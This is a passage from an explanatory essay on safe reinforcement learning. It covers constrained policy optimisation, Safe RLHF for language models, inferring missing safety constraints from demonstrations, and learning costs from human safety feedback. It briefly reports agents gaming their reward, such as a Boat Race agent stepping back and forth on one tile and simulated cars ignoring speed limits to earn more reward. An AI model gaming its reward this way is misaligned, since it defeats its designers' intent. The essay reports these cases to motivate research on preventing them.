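The agent improves its new policy in a learned simulation. A simulated episode ends whenever the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid these takeovers only where doing so earns more reward. As it collects data, its uncertainty shrinks and the safe policy takes over less often.

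Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known constants, random disturbances of a standard form and a model whose error estimates are correct. The practical version of their method estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, so the evidence for its safety is experimental.

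The tests of SOOPER covered five simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym. All the methods compared started from the same safe policy, which came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task, and on each one it did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within it. One of the other methods was a primal-dual method, which doesn't guarantee staying within the budget during learning. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy, again without exceeding the budget. That result is an average over five training runs on a single task.

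The algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues chooses how much weight to put on safety once per episode instead of at every step. It computes policies for different weights and estimates the cost of each one pessimistically. It then repeatedly halves the range of weights to find roughly the smallest one that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. If even the largest weight fails, the agent uses the known safe policy for that episode. In effect, the algorithm searches for the multiplier by calculation, whereas the agent in the box world had to jam boxes to find it.

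The number of episodes the agent spends on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. The bound on that number is also proportional to 1/ξ², where ξ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit. The theory covers only environments where the transitions are linear in a known set of features, and its bound on lost reward grows with at least the fourth power of the episode length. It shows that safe learning is possible without a list of all states, but I wouldn't use it to predict how long a robot would need to learn.

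Li and colleagues show that how well the agent can keep within the limits while learning depends on what the designer knows in advance. If the designer knows a policy that meets the limits with room to spare, every policy the agent tries can stay within them with high probability, even if the designer has to estimate the known policy's costs. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a slow, rule-based controller as the known policy. If the designer knows no such policy, the agent has to find a safe one first. The total violation then stays below a constant that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but it may not be zero.

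### An average says little about one episode

Kitamura et al. and Li et al. describe their results as "zero violation", meaning that each policy's *expected* cost is within the limit. An agent that jams a quarter of the boxes therefore has zero violation if the limit is 0.25.

A limit on the average cost also limits how often single episodes can have a high cost. Since costs are never negative, a budget of d means that the total cost can reach c in at most a fraction d/c of episodes. With a budget of 1, at most 1% of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. To keep the chance of any violation at or below one in a thousand, the designer can use an indicator cost and set the budget to 0.001.

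Such small budgets are hard to learn from. If an agent breaks the requirement in one episode out of 1,000 and the algorithm uses 20 episodes per update, 98% of updates include no violation. The multiplier falls slowly over these updates, then jumps when a violation appears. The algorithm needs much larger batches, a simulator that produces the dangerous situation more often, or a cost that also counts near misses.

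Another option is to limit cost at every step. Kitamura and colleagues consider this too strict for many tasks. For example, a drone may briefly use a lot of power without harm, as long as it doesn't drain its battery. SOOPER's running total is closer to what a designer would want for such a task, because it tracks the cost the agent has incurred so far in the current episode. But its forecast of the remaining cost is still an average. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

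### Language models

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the same scheme to language models. People compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they could choose the more helpful answer without weighing its helpfulness against its harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They fine-tuned a language model to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using a multiplier on the cost that rose when the average exceeded the limit.

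Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this has a useful side effect. Let π₀ be the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. For a given multiplier, the best probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β)

There is only one such policy, so the ties that arose in the box world disappear. Suppose β is 1 and an agent in the box world starts by choosing its route with a fair coin. It then takes the short route with odds of exp(2 − λ) to 1. A multiplier of about 3.1 makes these odds 1 to 3, which is the 25% probability the designer wanted, and the agent no longer has to switch back and forth. The right multiplier now depends on the starting model and β as well as the task.

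The limit still applies to an average, in this case over prompts. The cost model in *Safe RLHF* gives harmless answers negative scores, which can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. If 99 answers score −1 and one dangerous answer scores 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Counting harmless answers as zero prevents this offsetting. The average in the example then becomes 0.5, which exceeds the limit.

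The overall rate of harmful answers depends on the mix of prompts too. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests, and such requests make up 1% of its training prompts. Overall, it gives one harmful answer per 5,000 prompts. If users send dangerous requests ten times as often, the rate rises to one in 500, although neither the model nor the limit has changed. A developer can guard against this by setting a separate limit for dangerous requests, so that ordinary ones don't dilute the rate.

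## Can the missing requirement be inferred from demonstrations?

Constrained learning needs a cost function, and a designer who has forgotten a requirement can't supply one for it. But people often respect requirements that nobody has written down. Someone who moves boxes every day may keep them out of corners from habit. If that person takes seven steps to the goal when five would do, and loses two points as a result, a learner can guess that something is wrong with the shorter route.

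Constraint inference estimates a cost function from such clues. It assumes the demonstrator is competent, wants the visible reward R and respects the missing requirement. It learns from how people perform the task, unlike inverse reward design, described earlier, which learns from the reward a designer wrote.

### Ten detours

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a demonstrator usually picks a high-scoring trajectory but sometimes picks a worse one. Let C be a set of forbidden state–action pairs, and let R(ξ) be the total reward of a trajectory ξ. The probability that the demonstrator follows ξ is

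P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ contains nothing in C, and otherwise 0

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is exact only if each action has a single possible outcome.

Suppose the box world has just two routes, the short one with 45 visible points and the detour with 43. If nothing is forbidden, the probability of the detour is

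e⁴³ / (e⁴³ + e⁴⁵) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

Ten detours in a row then have a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. If C rules out the short route, the detour is the only permitted trajectory, so ten detours have a probability of 1.

Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of the constraint by about 8.4. A designer who began by giving the constraint a chance of one in a thousand should raise it to 37% after three detours and 83% after four. (Scobee and Sastry treat all the constraints they consider as equally likely at the start.)

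The strength of this evidence depends on how carefully the demonstrator pursues reward. Scobee and Sastry's full formula multiplies R(ξ) by a factor β, which is 1 in this example. With β = 0.1, an unconstrained demonstrator takes the detour 45% of the time and has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of taking it ten times in a row.

In larger problems, the method searches for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. The rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed, so a constraint can make them more likely only by lowering Z(C). The best constraint therefore rules out the most probable set of trajectories it can while still allowing every demonstrated one. Banning behavior that would be unlikely without the ban barely lowers Z(C), so the demonstrations provide almost no evidence for such a ban.

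Scobee and Sastry ran one of their tests on a 9-by-9 grid with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. From 100 simulated demonstrations, their method recovered several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for that goal has no reason to make that move. Missing the ban does no harm on this task, but it could on a task with the goal at the top left.

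The method also needs demonstrations without a single violation. Suppose that nine people take the detour and one takes the short route and jams the box. These demonstrations would have zero likelihood under a ban on the short route, so the method can't select that ban. Yet without any constraint, the chance of at most one short route in ten is only about 4 in 100 million.

### Which step was forbidden?

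The ten detours show that at least one step on the short route is forbidden, but they don't identify which. None of the short route's five steps occurs on the detour, because the state includes the box's position. Forbidding either the push into the corner or the last step to the goal after the box is stuck would block the short route. With only two routes, there are 31 ways to forbid one or more of the five steps, and all of them give the demonstrations a probability of 1.

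These 31 constraints lead to the same behaviour in this room but not in others. In a room with a second way to reach the goal, a robot that had learned to avoid only the last step would jam the box and then finish the other way.

Likelihood alone also favours bans that are far too broad. If the method may choose any set of state–action pairs, it forbids everything that the demonstrators didn't do, and the robot can only copy them. Scobee and Sastry suggest restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising the size of the constraint set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes such a penalty, α, in its statement of the objective. In the box world, forbidding one step of the short route raises the log-likelihood by 21.3, and forbidding more steps doesn't raise it further. If α is subtracted from the log-likelihood for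 each forbidden step, any α between 0 and 21.3 leads to a ban on exactly one step, but the choice among the five remains arbitrary.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm uses simple bans, each on one state, one action or one feature. Each round adds the ban that removes the most remaining probability, and the algorithm stops when another ban would hardly improve the match with the demonstrations. After two rounds, it has removed at least 75% as much probability as the best pair of bans would. With more rounds, this guarantee falls towards 63% but never below it.

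Considering only simple bans can remove some of the ambiguity. "Never move down" can't be the rule, because the detour includes a step down. If the state description has a feature for "box in a corner", a ban on that feature explains the detours and also applies in other rooms. But a ban on the single state in which the box first gets stuck explains them equally well.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated a reward from people who crossed the empty room, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for forbidden ones. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three squares of clear floor as forbidden.

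Recordings of mistakes could narrow down what the missing requirement is. If someone labels a recording as bad and it ends just after the push, the last step to the goal can't be the whole problem. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose learning from both good and bad examples, with rules expressed in ordinary language. They report fewer violations in a text-based navigation game after the danger zones moved. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and the method requires someone who can recognise a bad example.

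### From grids to simulated robots

Checking each state and action separately is impossible when a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of bans with a neural network, ζ(s, a), which rates each step between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The rating of a trajectory, ζ(ξ), is the product of the ratings of its steps. Training repeats this loop:

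1. Train a policy to maximise R while keeping the average of 1 − ζ(ξ) close to zero. This uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in the previous section, and a bonus for randomness.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network to raise the ratings of the demonstrators' trajectories and lower those of the policy's trajectories.

The direction of the adjustment in step 3 is

(average of ∇log ζ(ξ) over demonstrations) − (average of ∇log ζ(ξ) over the policy's trajectories)

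where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. When the policy behaves like the demonstrators, the two averages cancel and learning stops.

In the box world, the first policy takes the short route 88% of the time and the demonstrators never take it, so the rating of that route falls. Once the rating reaches 0.01, a policy that follows the probability formula takes the short route only about 7% of the time. The network can reach 0.01 by rating one step 0.01 or by rating all five steps about 0.4, and the likelihood is the same either way. Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours ratings near 1, but it applies to whole trajectories, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

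One test of the method used a version of Boat Race in which stepping back and forth on one tile earns more reward than going round the track. The demonstrator went round, and the agent learned to do so too. The other tests used two standard simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Both can move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden requirement was not to go more than three units backwards. In all three environments, the agent matched the demonstrator's performance. So did an agent trained with an adapted version of an existing imitation method, but one that used a simple classifier to separate good trajectories from bad did much worse.

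The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, a simple one that earns reward for moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the constraints from their method, both robots performed as well as an expert. With those from the imitation method and the classifier, the robots committed no violations but earned less than an agent trained without the constraint, evidently because the learned constraints ruled out too much. A designer who looked only at the violation count would have rated all three methods equally.

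Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to rating whole trajectories. One unfamiliar step can give an entire trajectory a low rating, and small doubts compound, so 100 steps rated 0.99 each give a trajectory rating of only 0.37. High reward can also outweigh a doubtful rating, so the agent may take an unsafe route when it is merely unsure whether the route is safe.

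Their algorithm, SafeQIL, instead estimates the value of each action, counting task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in states that don't. It also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the action in the most similar demonstrated state. An agent that has strayed can still gain by returning to states like the demonstrated ones. Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL compares well with earlier algorithms on benchmark tasks. But it doesn't identify the constraint, so the designer gets a more careful agent without learning which requirement was missing.

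### Demonstrators with different goals

So far, the agent has been given the demonstrators' reward functions, apart from the missing requirement. On a real road, drivers have different destinations and preferences, and nobody can write down each driver's reward function. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can learn the safety requirement from such drivers without knowing their rewards, provided that they all drive safely.

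Their method, CoCoRL, uses the fact that expected cost is linear. If two policies are within a budget, a mixture that uses one on some days and the other on the rest has a cost between theirs, so it is within the budget too. Suppose a robot watches three people move boxes and records these made-up averages:

| Person | Boxes jammed per day | Rugs crossed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
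| Cem | 0 | 0 |

A robot that worked like Ana on half of all days and like Ben on the other half would average 0.15 jams and 0.3 crossings. Whatever the limits are, this is safe if Ana and Ben are safe. All the mixtures together fill a triangle, which consists of the points where neither number is negative and

2 × jams + crossings ≤ 0.6

The robot can maximise any new reward subject to this inequality. Every policy whose averages lie in the triangle is safe, so the robot doesn't have to copy the demonstrators. This guarantee holds only if the true cost is a weighted sum of the quantities that the robot records.

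A policy with 0.3 jams and 0.6 crossings lies outside the triangle, although Ana had 0.3 jams and Ben had 0.6 crossings. If each kind of damage has its own limit, this policy could be safe. If one cleaner has to deal with both kinds, it might not be. The demonstrations fit either explanation, so the robot stays inside the triangle. Lindner and colleagues prove that no policy outside the set of mixtures can be guaranteed safe, because for any such policy there are constraints that fit the demonstrations and forbid it.

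The set grows as the robot watches more people. If the demonstrators optimise rewards of the same kind as the robot's future tasks, the reward the robot loses by staying inside the set eventually shrinks to zero. But this may take a very large number of demonstrations. The number needed depends on how many corners the true safe set has, and with 10 constraints and 10 features that could be around 100,000.

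Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. Its policies were safe on the original tasks, with new goals, and after a change in how reliably actions worked. They compared it with three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, none of which learned safe policies. Choosing the best of the demonstrated policies was safe until the environment changed, because the same policy then visited the restricted cells at different rates. CoCoRL kept the limits and found a new policy that met them.

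They also used a driving simulator with a four-way junction. In one test, the agent watched simulated cars turn left and right, then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among cautious drivers and had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes its optimiser found no policy within the limits, so the car waited at the junction. Cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, because crashing also lowered their reward. But they ignored speed limits and safe distances, because keeping to them would have reduced their reward.

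### Ban, penalty or preference?

A demonstrator who takes the detour may be obeying a ban or merely avoiding a penalty. If the demonstrator loses 10 points for a jammed box, the short route is worth 35 points and the detour is worth 43. The probability of ten detours in a row is then 99.7%, so ten observations aren't enough to distinguish this penalty from a ban.

Tasks with different temptations can narrow the range. This table shows the best choice for a demonstrator in three rooms where jamming the box saves different numbers of points:

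| Points saved by jamming the box | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 50 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| 20 | Shortcut | Detour | Detour |
| 100 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour |

A demonstrator who takes the detour in all three rooms either obeys a ban or puts the penalty above 100 points. A fourth room could raise this lower bound, but no finite set of rooms can prove that the demonstrator is obeying a ban. This often doesn't matter to a designer, as long as breaking the rule would gain the robot no more in future tasks than it would have gained the demonstrator.

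The problem is harder when the reward is unknown, because the demonstrator may take the detour for another reason, such as a window with a nice view. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why one environment may not be enough to rule this out. If the demonstrator's objective includes a suitable bonus for randomness, and some policy stays strictly within the limits, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained problem with the reward R − λC for the right multiplier λ. More demonstrations from the same environment therefore can't show whether C was a constraint or just something the demonstrator disliked.

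The multiplier λ depends on the environment, so the difference appears when the environment changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study demonstrators with known constraints and unknown rewards, and prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to work with new dynamics and new constraints only if the demonstrations determine the true reward up to an added constant. Having several demonstrators also helps in practice. If ten people with different destinations all keep boxes out of corners, a shared requirement is a better explanation than ten separate preferences for windows.

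### Is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning enough?

The training loop of Anwar and colleagues adjusts a cost function, a multiplier and a policy, each of which depends on the other two. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) point out that the multiplier is redundant when the cost function can have any scale. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 5 lowers the reward by as much as a cost of 5 with no multiplier. One can therefore learn the product of the two as a single penalty subtracted from the known reward R, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

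Hugessen and colleagues compared the simpler method with the usual one on five simulated robots. With some adjustments for stability, the simpler method earned more reward before the first violation and, on most measures, violated constraints in fewer episodes. They don't claim that their method is always better, because the results varied a lot from run to run and the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms.

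In one of their tests, on HalfCheetah, both methods ended with almost no violations even when 80% of the demonstrations contained one. This is surprising, given that a single violation can make Scobee and Sastry's method fail. A possible reason is that a demonstration counted as unsafe if it contained even one violation, so most of its steps may still have been safe.

Lindner and colleagues prove that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee safety, which seems to conflict with this favourable result. Their proof relies on problems like the earlier example of watching two regions, where every ordinary reward has an optimal policy that breaks a limit. The constraints in Hugessen and colleagues' tests were mostly bans on certain positions, which a large enough penalty can enforce. The simpler method may therefore work well for bans but fail for budgets above zero.

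Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches theoretically by deriving upper bounds on the number of samples needed to learn all the penalties, or all the cost functions, that would explain a demonstrator's policy. Ignoring other constants, the bound for cost functions is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The difference in samples actually needed may be smaller, since these are only upper bounds.

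The extra samples are used to work out which actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's own. In Yue and colleagues' definition, a cost function fits only if each of these actions leads to extra cost and the other actions that the demonstrator avoided do not. This formalizes the idea that a competent person gives up reward only for a reason. The definition concerns the total cost from an action onwards, so it still doesn't identify which step is forbidden.

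Penalties are easier to learn, but they can fail in a new environment. Yue and colleagues show that a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel out a learned penalty, just as a longer detour cancelled out the fixed penalty in the box world. A learned cost function still protects wherever the critical parts of the two environments overlap. When Lindner and colleagues transferred a learned penalty to a new task in their driving tests, violations became much more frequent.

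Hugessen and colleagues suggest combining the two. The designer can learn the penalty by the simpler method, then treat it as a cost function in the new environment and use constrained learning to find a new multiplier. This seems the best choice for bans, because it needs fewer samples and doesn't depend on the old multiplier.

### When the demonstrators miss it too

All these methods use the demonstrators' behaviour as the standard of safety. If the demonstrators have never thought about jammed boxes, they take the short route. A demonstrator under no constraint would take it ten times in a row with probability 28%, so ten such demonstrations are not unusual. The inference that the demonstrators weren't avoiding anything is correct, but the robot still jams boxes.

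Such a blind spot can make CoCoRL's safety guarantee false. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, jams one box a day and nobody realises that this is unsafe. Dan's averages become a new corner of the safe set, and a robot rewarded for speed will aim for that corner. More demonstrations can only enlarge the set, so even a thousand careful people can't remove Dan's averages from it.

Demonstrators can also know about a requirement but never face a situation where it applies, just as tests on bare floors can't show how a policy behaves around rugs. Designers should therefore collect demonstrations where the robot will work, preferably from people who know the place.

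The opposite error is to infer a requirement that doesn't exist. If a person walks around a table because they can't jump over it, a robot may conclude that jumping over it is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry deliberately include both rules and physical limits among their constraints. In their example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of the law and below an acceleration of 4 m/s² because of its engine. A car with a more powerful engine that learned from it would needlessly inherit the second limit. A demonstrator may also avoid a shortcut only because they don't know about it.

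Finally, the robot may lack a feature that the requirement depends on. In the corridor from the discussion of rewards, a robot may keep left or keep right but must not switch sides. Suppose CoCoRL records only how many of the two sections the robot passes on each side. One demonstrator keeps left, averaging 2 sections on the left and 0 on the right, and another keeps right, averaging 0 and 2. A robot that switches sides averages 1 and 1, halfway between them, so CoCoRL accepts it as safe. The theorem doesn't apply because no weighted sum of these two numbers can express the rule.

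Now suppose a rug lies across the short route on half of all days, the person takes the detour only on those days, and the robot's description leaves out the rug. In ten days, the robot sees five short routes and five detours. It can't infer a ban on the short route, because the person often takes it. It might infer a budget of one short route every two days, but it would choose those days without regard to the rug and so dirty the rug on about a quarter of all days.

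In this case, a demonstrator who pursued R without any constraint would have only a 0.3% probability of taking exactly five detours in ten days. Such a low probability suggests that the person was responding to something missing from the robot's description. The designer would have to ask them what it was.

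## Can the missing requirement be learned from warnings and other feedback?

People who can't state a requirement can often tell when an agent has broken it. Someone may never think to tell a robot's designer about their rug, but will object to finding it dirty. An agent can learn from such reactions even if nobody can demonstrate the task. However, it usually has to break the requirement first, at least in a simulator, because otherwise people have nothing to object to.

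A person can give feedback on a single action or a whole episode, or say which of two episodes was better. Less informative feedback leaves more for the agent to infer.

### Labels for single actions

Saisubramanian and colleagues, who gave the example of the rug, have people label individual actions by whether they cause a side effect. From these labels the agent learns a cost function, Ĉ(s, a), which also covers similar actions that nobody has labelled. It then solves this problem:

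minimise J_Ĉ(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ (highest possible J_R) − slack

The slack is the most visible reward that the designer is willing to give up. In the box world, the agent needs a slack of at least 2 points to take the detour every time. A house with an antique carpet and a doormat gives it more to choose from (the numbers are made up):

| Route | Visible reward | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet and the doormat | 40 | 10 |
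| Over the doormat only | 37 | 1 |
| Around both | 30 | 0 |

With no slack, the agent crosses both the carpet and the doormat. With a slack of 3 it avoids the carpet, and with a slack of 10 it avoids the doormat too. If the slack is 5 and the agent may choose at random, it goes around both on two days out of seven and crosses only the doormat on the others. Its average reward is then 35 and its average cost is about 0.7.

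A designer may find it easier to set a slack than a budget, because the slack is in the units of the task, such as seconds of delay. A slack also guarantees that the problem has a solution, since the policy with the highest visible reward meets the constraint. But like a fixed penalty, a slack doesn't limit the damage when the environment changes. If someone moves a sofa so that avoiding the carpet lowers the visible reward by 4 points instead of 3, an agent with a slack of 3 will go back to crossing the carpet at least some of the time.

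Too much slack causes a milder problem. With a slack of 15, an agent that goes around both and then wanders for five steps has the same cost as one that goes straight to its goal, so the agent also needs a rule that breaks ties in favour of reward.

The main obstacle is the number of labels. Labelling every action in every state of a 10-by-10 box world would take about 40,000 judgements.

### Labels for whole episodes

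A person can judge a whole recording of an agent's behavior much faster than they can judge each action in it. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) divide each recording into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. A segment can be as long as the whole episode.

The agent then has to work out which steps made a segment unsafe. Let p(s, a) be its estimate of the probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the product of the step estimates can serve as the estimate for the segment. Fitting this product to the labels fails for long segments because even estimates slightly below 1 multiply to a number near zero, as they did in the trajectory ratings of the previous section. If an untrained network rates each of 500 steps at 0.5, the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and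 training becomes unstable.

Chirra and colleagues instead copy each segment's label to all its steps and train an ordinary classifier. An unsafe step always gets the label "unsafe", while a safe step gets a mixture of labels. The best estimate for a step is

p(s, a) = (number of times it appears in safe segments) / (number of times it appears in any segment)

The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise. A harmless step that appears in 40 segments, 25 of them unsafe, has a p of 15/40 = 0.375, so it wrongly gets a cost of 1.

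In the box world, this makes the budget stricter than the designer intended. The first of the five steps on the short route pushes the box into the corner, and the other four can happen only once the box is stuck. With one label per episode, those four steps never appear in a safe recording, so all five steps get a cost of 1. Each jam then has a learned cost of 5 instead of 1. With a budget of 0.25, the agent will jam one box in 20, although the designer would have accepted one in four.

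Such errors are at least on the cautious side. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost of a policy is never below its true cost, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned function also meets it in reality. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that every state receives some feedback, and that the designer knows the budget.

The overestimates can persist because the agent avoids regions that the learned function wrongly marks as costly, so it never collects the recordings that would correct the error. The evaluator does correct underestimates, because the agent enters those regions. Chirra and colleagues found that agents became too cautious when training kept only the most recent feedback. Raising the budget slightly improved one agent's performance, but the guarantee then holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which the designer can't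 measure.

To save the evaluator's time, the method selects only recordings that contain enough states the evaluator has not seen before. As the agent's behaviour settles, fewer recordings qualify, so the evaluator has fewer to review. In a comparison with about 2,000 recordings per method, this selection rule worked better than choosing recordings at random or choosing those on which the classifier was least certain.

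The table shows some of the results on simulated robots. The robot must stay between two boundaries in the Circle tasks, keep below a speed limit in Walker2d, and avoid obstacles in the Goal tasks. The return is a percentage of the return from the best run of a standard multiplier method that was given the true cost.

| Task | Recordings judged | Labels per recording | Return | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
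| Point Circle | 890 | 1 | 80% | 1.9% of steps |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 1 | 65% | 0.5% of steps |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1 | 94% | 0.05% of steps |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 94% | 35 per episode (budget 40) |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | 1,000 | 89% | 41 per episode (budget 40) |

A person who spent a minute on each of the 890 recordings for Point Circle would need about 15 hours to label them. In the Goal tasks, the robot touches obstacles so briefly that the method needed a label for every step, or 7.9 million labels for Point Goal. At one label per second, that would take a person about three months of nonstop work. Chirra and colleagues generated the labels using a script with access to the true cost, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can use such labels, but not that anyone could supply them. The driving tasks also needed a label for every step, because an untrained car drives so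 badly that an evaluator would mark every long segment as unsafe.

A learned cost function can be used to train other robots. Chirra and colleagues learned one from a simple robot, leaving out measurements of the robot's own body, and used it to train a four-legged robot on the same tasks without further feedback. The four-legged robot earned about three quarters as much reward on the Circle task, and four fifths as much on the Goal task, as it did when trained on the true cost, with slightly fewer violations.

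#### When the budget is unknown too

An evaluator may tolerate a few small violations and reject an episode only when they add up. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that each recording has one label, safe or unsafe, and that the agent doesn't know the cost function or the budget that determine the label.

The model reads a recording step by step and estimates the probability that the evaluator would call it safe so far. The credit for a step is the new probability divided by the previous one. Suppose the probability is 0.99 after each of the first two steps, 0.95 after the third and 0.19 after the fourth. The second step has a credit of 1 because it left the probability unchanged. The fourth has a credit of 0.19/0.95 = 0.2, so it gets most of the blame. Multiplying all the credits gives the final probability, 0.19, so the model can learn them from one label per recording.

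Taking the negative logarithm of each credit turns it into an ordinary cost, and a multiplier method can then keep the average total below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This ensures that the estimated share of safe episodes is at least 90%, but it is stricter than necessary. If nine episodes have a probability of 1 of being safe and the tenth has 0.19, the average probability is about 0.92, which meets the 90% target, but the average cost is 0.166, which exceeds the 0.105 limit.

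This kind of blame depends on what happened earlier in the episode. In the experiments, an episode was unsafe if it contained more than 25 violations, and the blame peaked around the 25th. The agent therefore needs a summary of the episode so far in its state. Low and Kumar also tried learning an explicit cost function and budget, but many combinations of the two fit the labels equally well, and the resulting policies often broke the true limit. On one task, a hopping robot averaged 284 violations.

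The next table compares the model based on credits with the method of Chirra and colleagues, which was told the budget of 25.

| Task | Chirra and colleagues: recordings | Violations | Reward | Low and Kumar: recordings | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 3,244 | 1.6 | 41.9 | 5,830 | 16.2 | 43.2 |
| Car Circle | 7,479 | 33.8 | 14.3 | 4,005 | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| Ant | 9,036 | 5.8 | 2,221 | 4,657 | 19.5 | 2,885 |
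| Walker2d | 15,227 | 0.3 | 2,798 | 5,735 | 24.1 | 2,211 |

Low and Kumar's agents averaged fewer than 25 violations on each of the 12 tasks. But the Walker2d average over eight training runs was 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9, so some runs probably ended above the limit of 25. Both methods also had the advantage of starting with existing recordings, which a script had labelled.

### Comparisons between episodes

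People may find it easier to say which of two recordings is safer than to say where the limit lies. In the usual model of such judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person finds recording 1 safer than recording 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ(recording 1) − Ĉ(recording 2)))

where Ĉ is the learned total cost. Only the difference matters. Adding 100 to the cost of every recording leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show whether both recordings are acceptable or both are terrible.

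In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) therefore also ask whether each recording is safe. They treat this label as a comparison with an imaginary recording exactly at the limit, and fix that recording's learned cost at zero, so the model learns the budget along with the costs. Safe recordings should then have negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs, and the agent has to keep its average cost at or below zero.

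Even a model that gets every comparison and every label right can misjudge the average. Suppose the true limit is an average of 10, and a policy produces these ten episodes:

| Episodes | True cost | True cost minus limit | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | −5 | −1 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| Average | 11.2 | 1.2 | −0.5 |

The learned costs rank the episodes correctly and have the right sign, but the policy seems safe when it is over the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this is typical, because one accident often leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to hit it again, so a few episodes have very large costs, while the Bradley–Terry model tends to learn costs that are distributed symmetrically.

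Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to put unsafe recordings above some positive number δ instead of just above zero. They prove that this raises the learned costs of unsafe recordings, but the raised costs can still be wrong. In the example, adding 2 to the cost of each unsafe episode still gives an average of −0.1, while adding 3 gives 0.1 and reveals the problem. Li and colleagues adjust δ during training until the model classifies the same share of recordings as unsafe as the evaluator does. That wouldn't help here, because the model already has the correct share, two in ten. The labels don't record that one episode was 25 times as far over the limit as the other.

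In the experiments, the remedy nonetheless worked well. This table gives the average violations on three navigation tasks, with the return in brackets:

| Task | Limit | Li and colleagues | Bradley–Terry without δ | Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push | 35 | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button | 40 | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

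A δ of 1 gave the best results on Goal and Push, while a δ of 2 made the agent too cautious. The training also rewards the model for spreading its costs out, which gives the agent a clearer signal. Without this addition, an agent on the Goal task averaged 25 violations halfway through training instead of 18.

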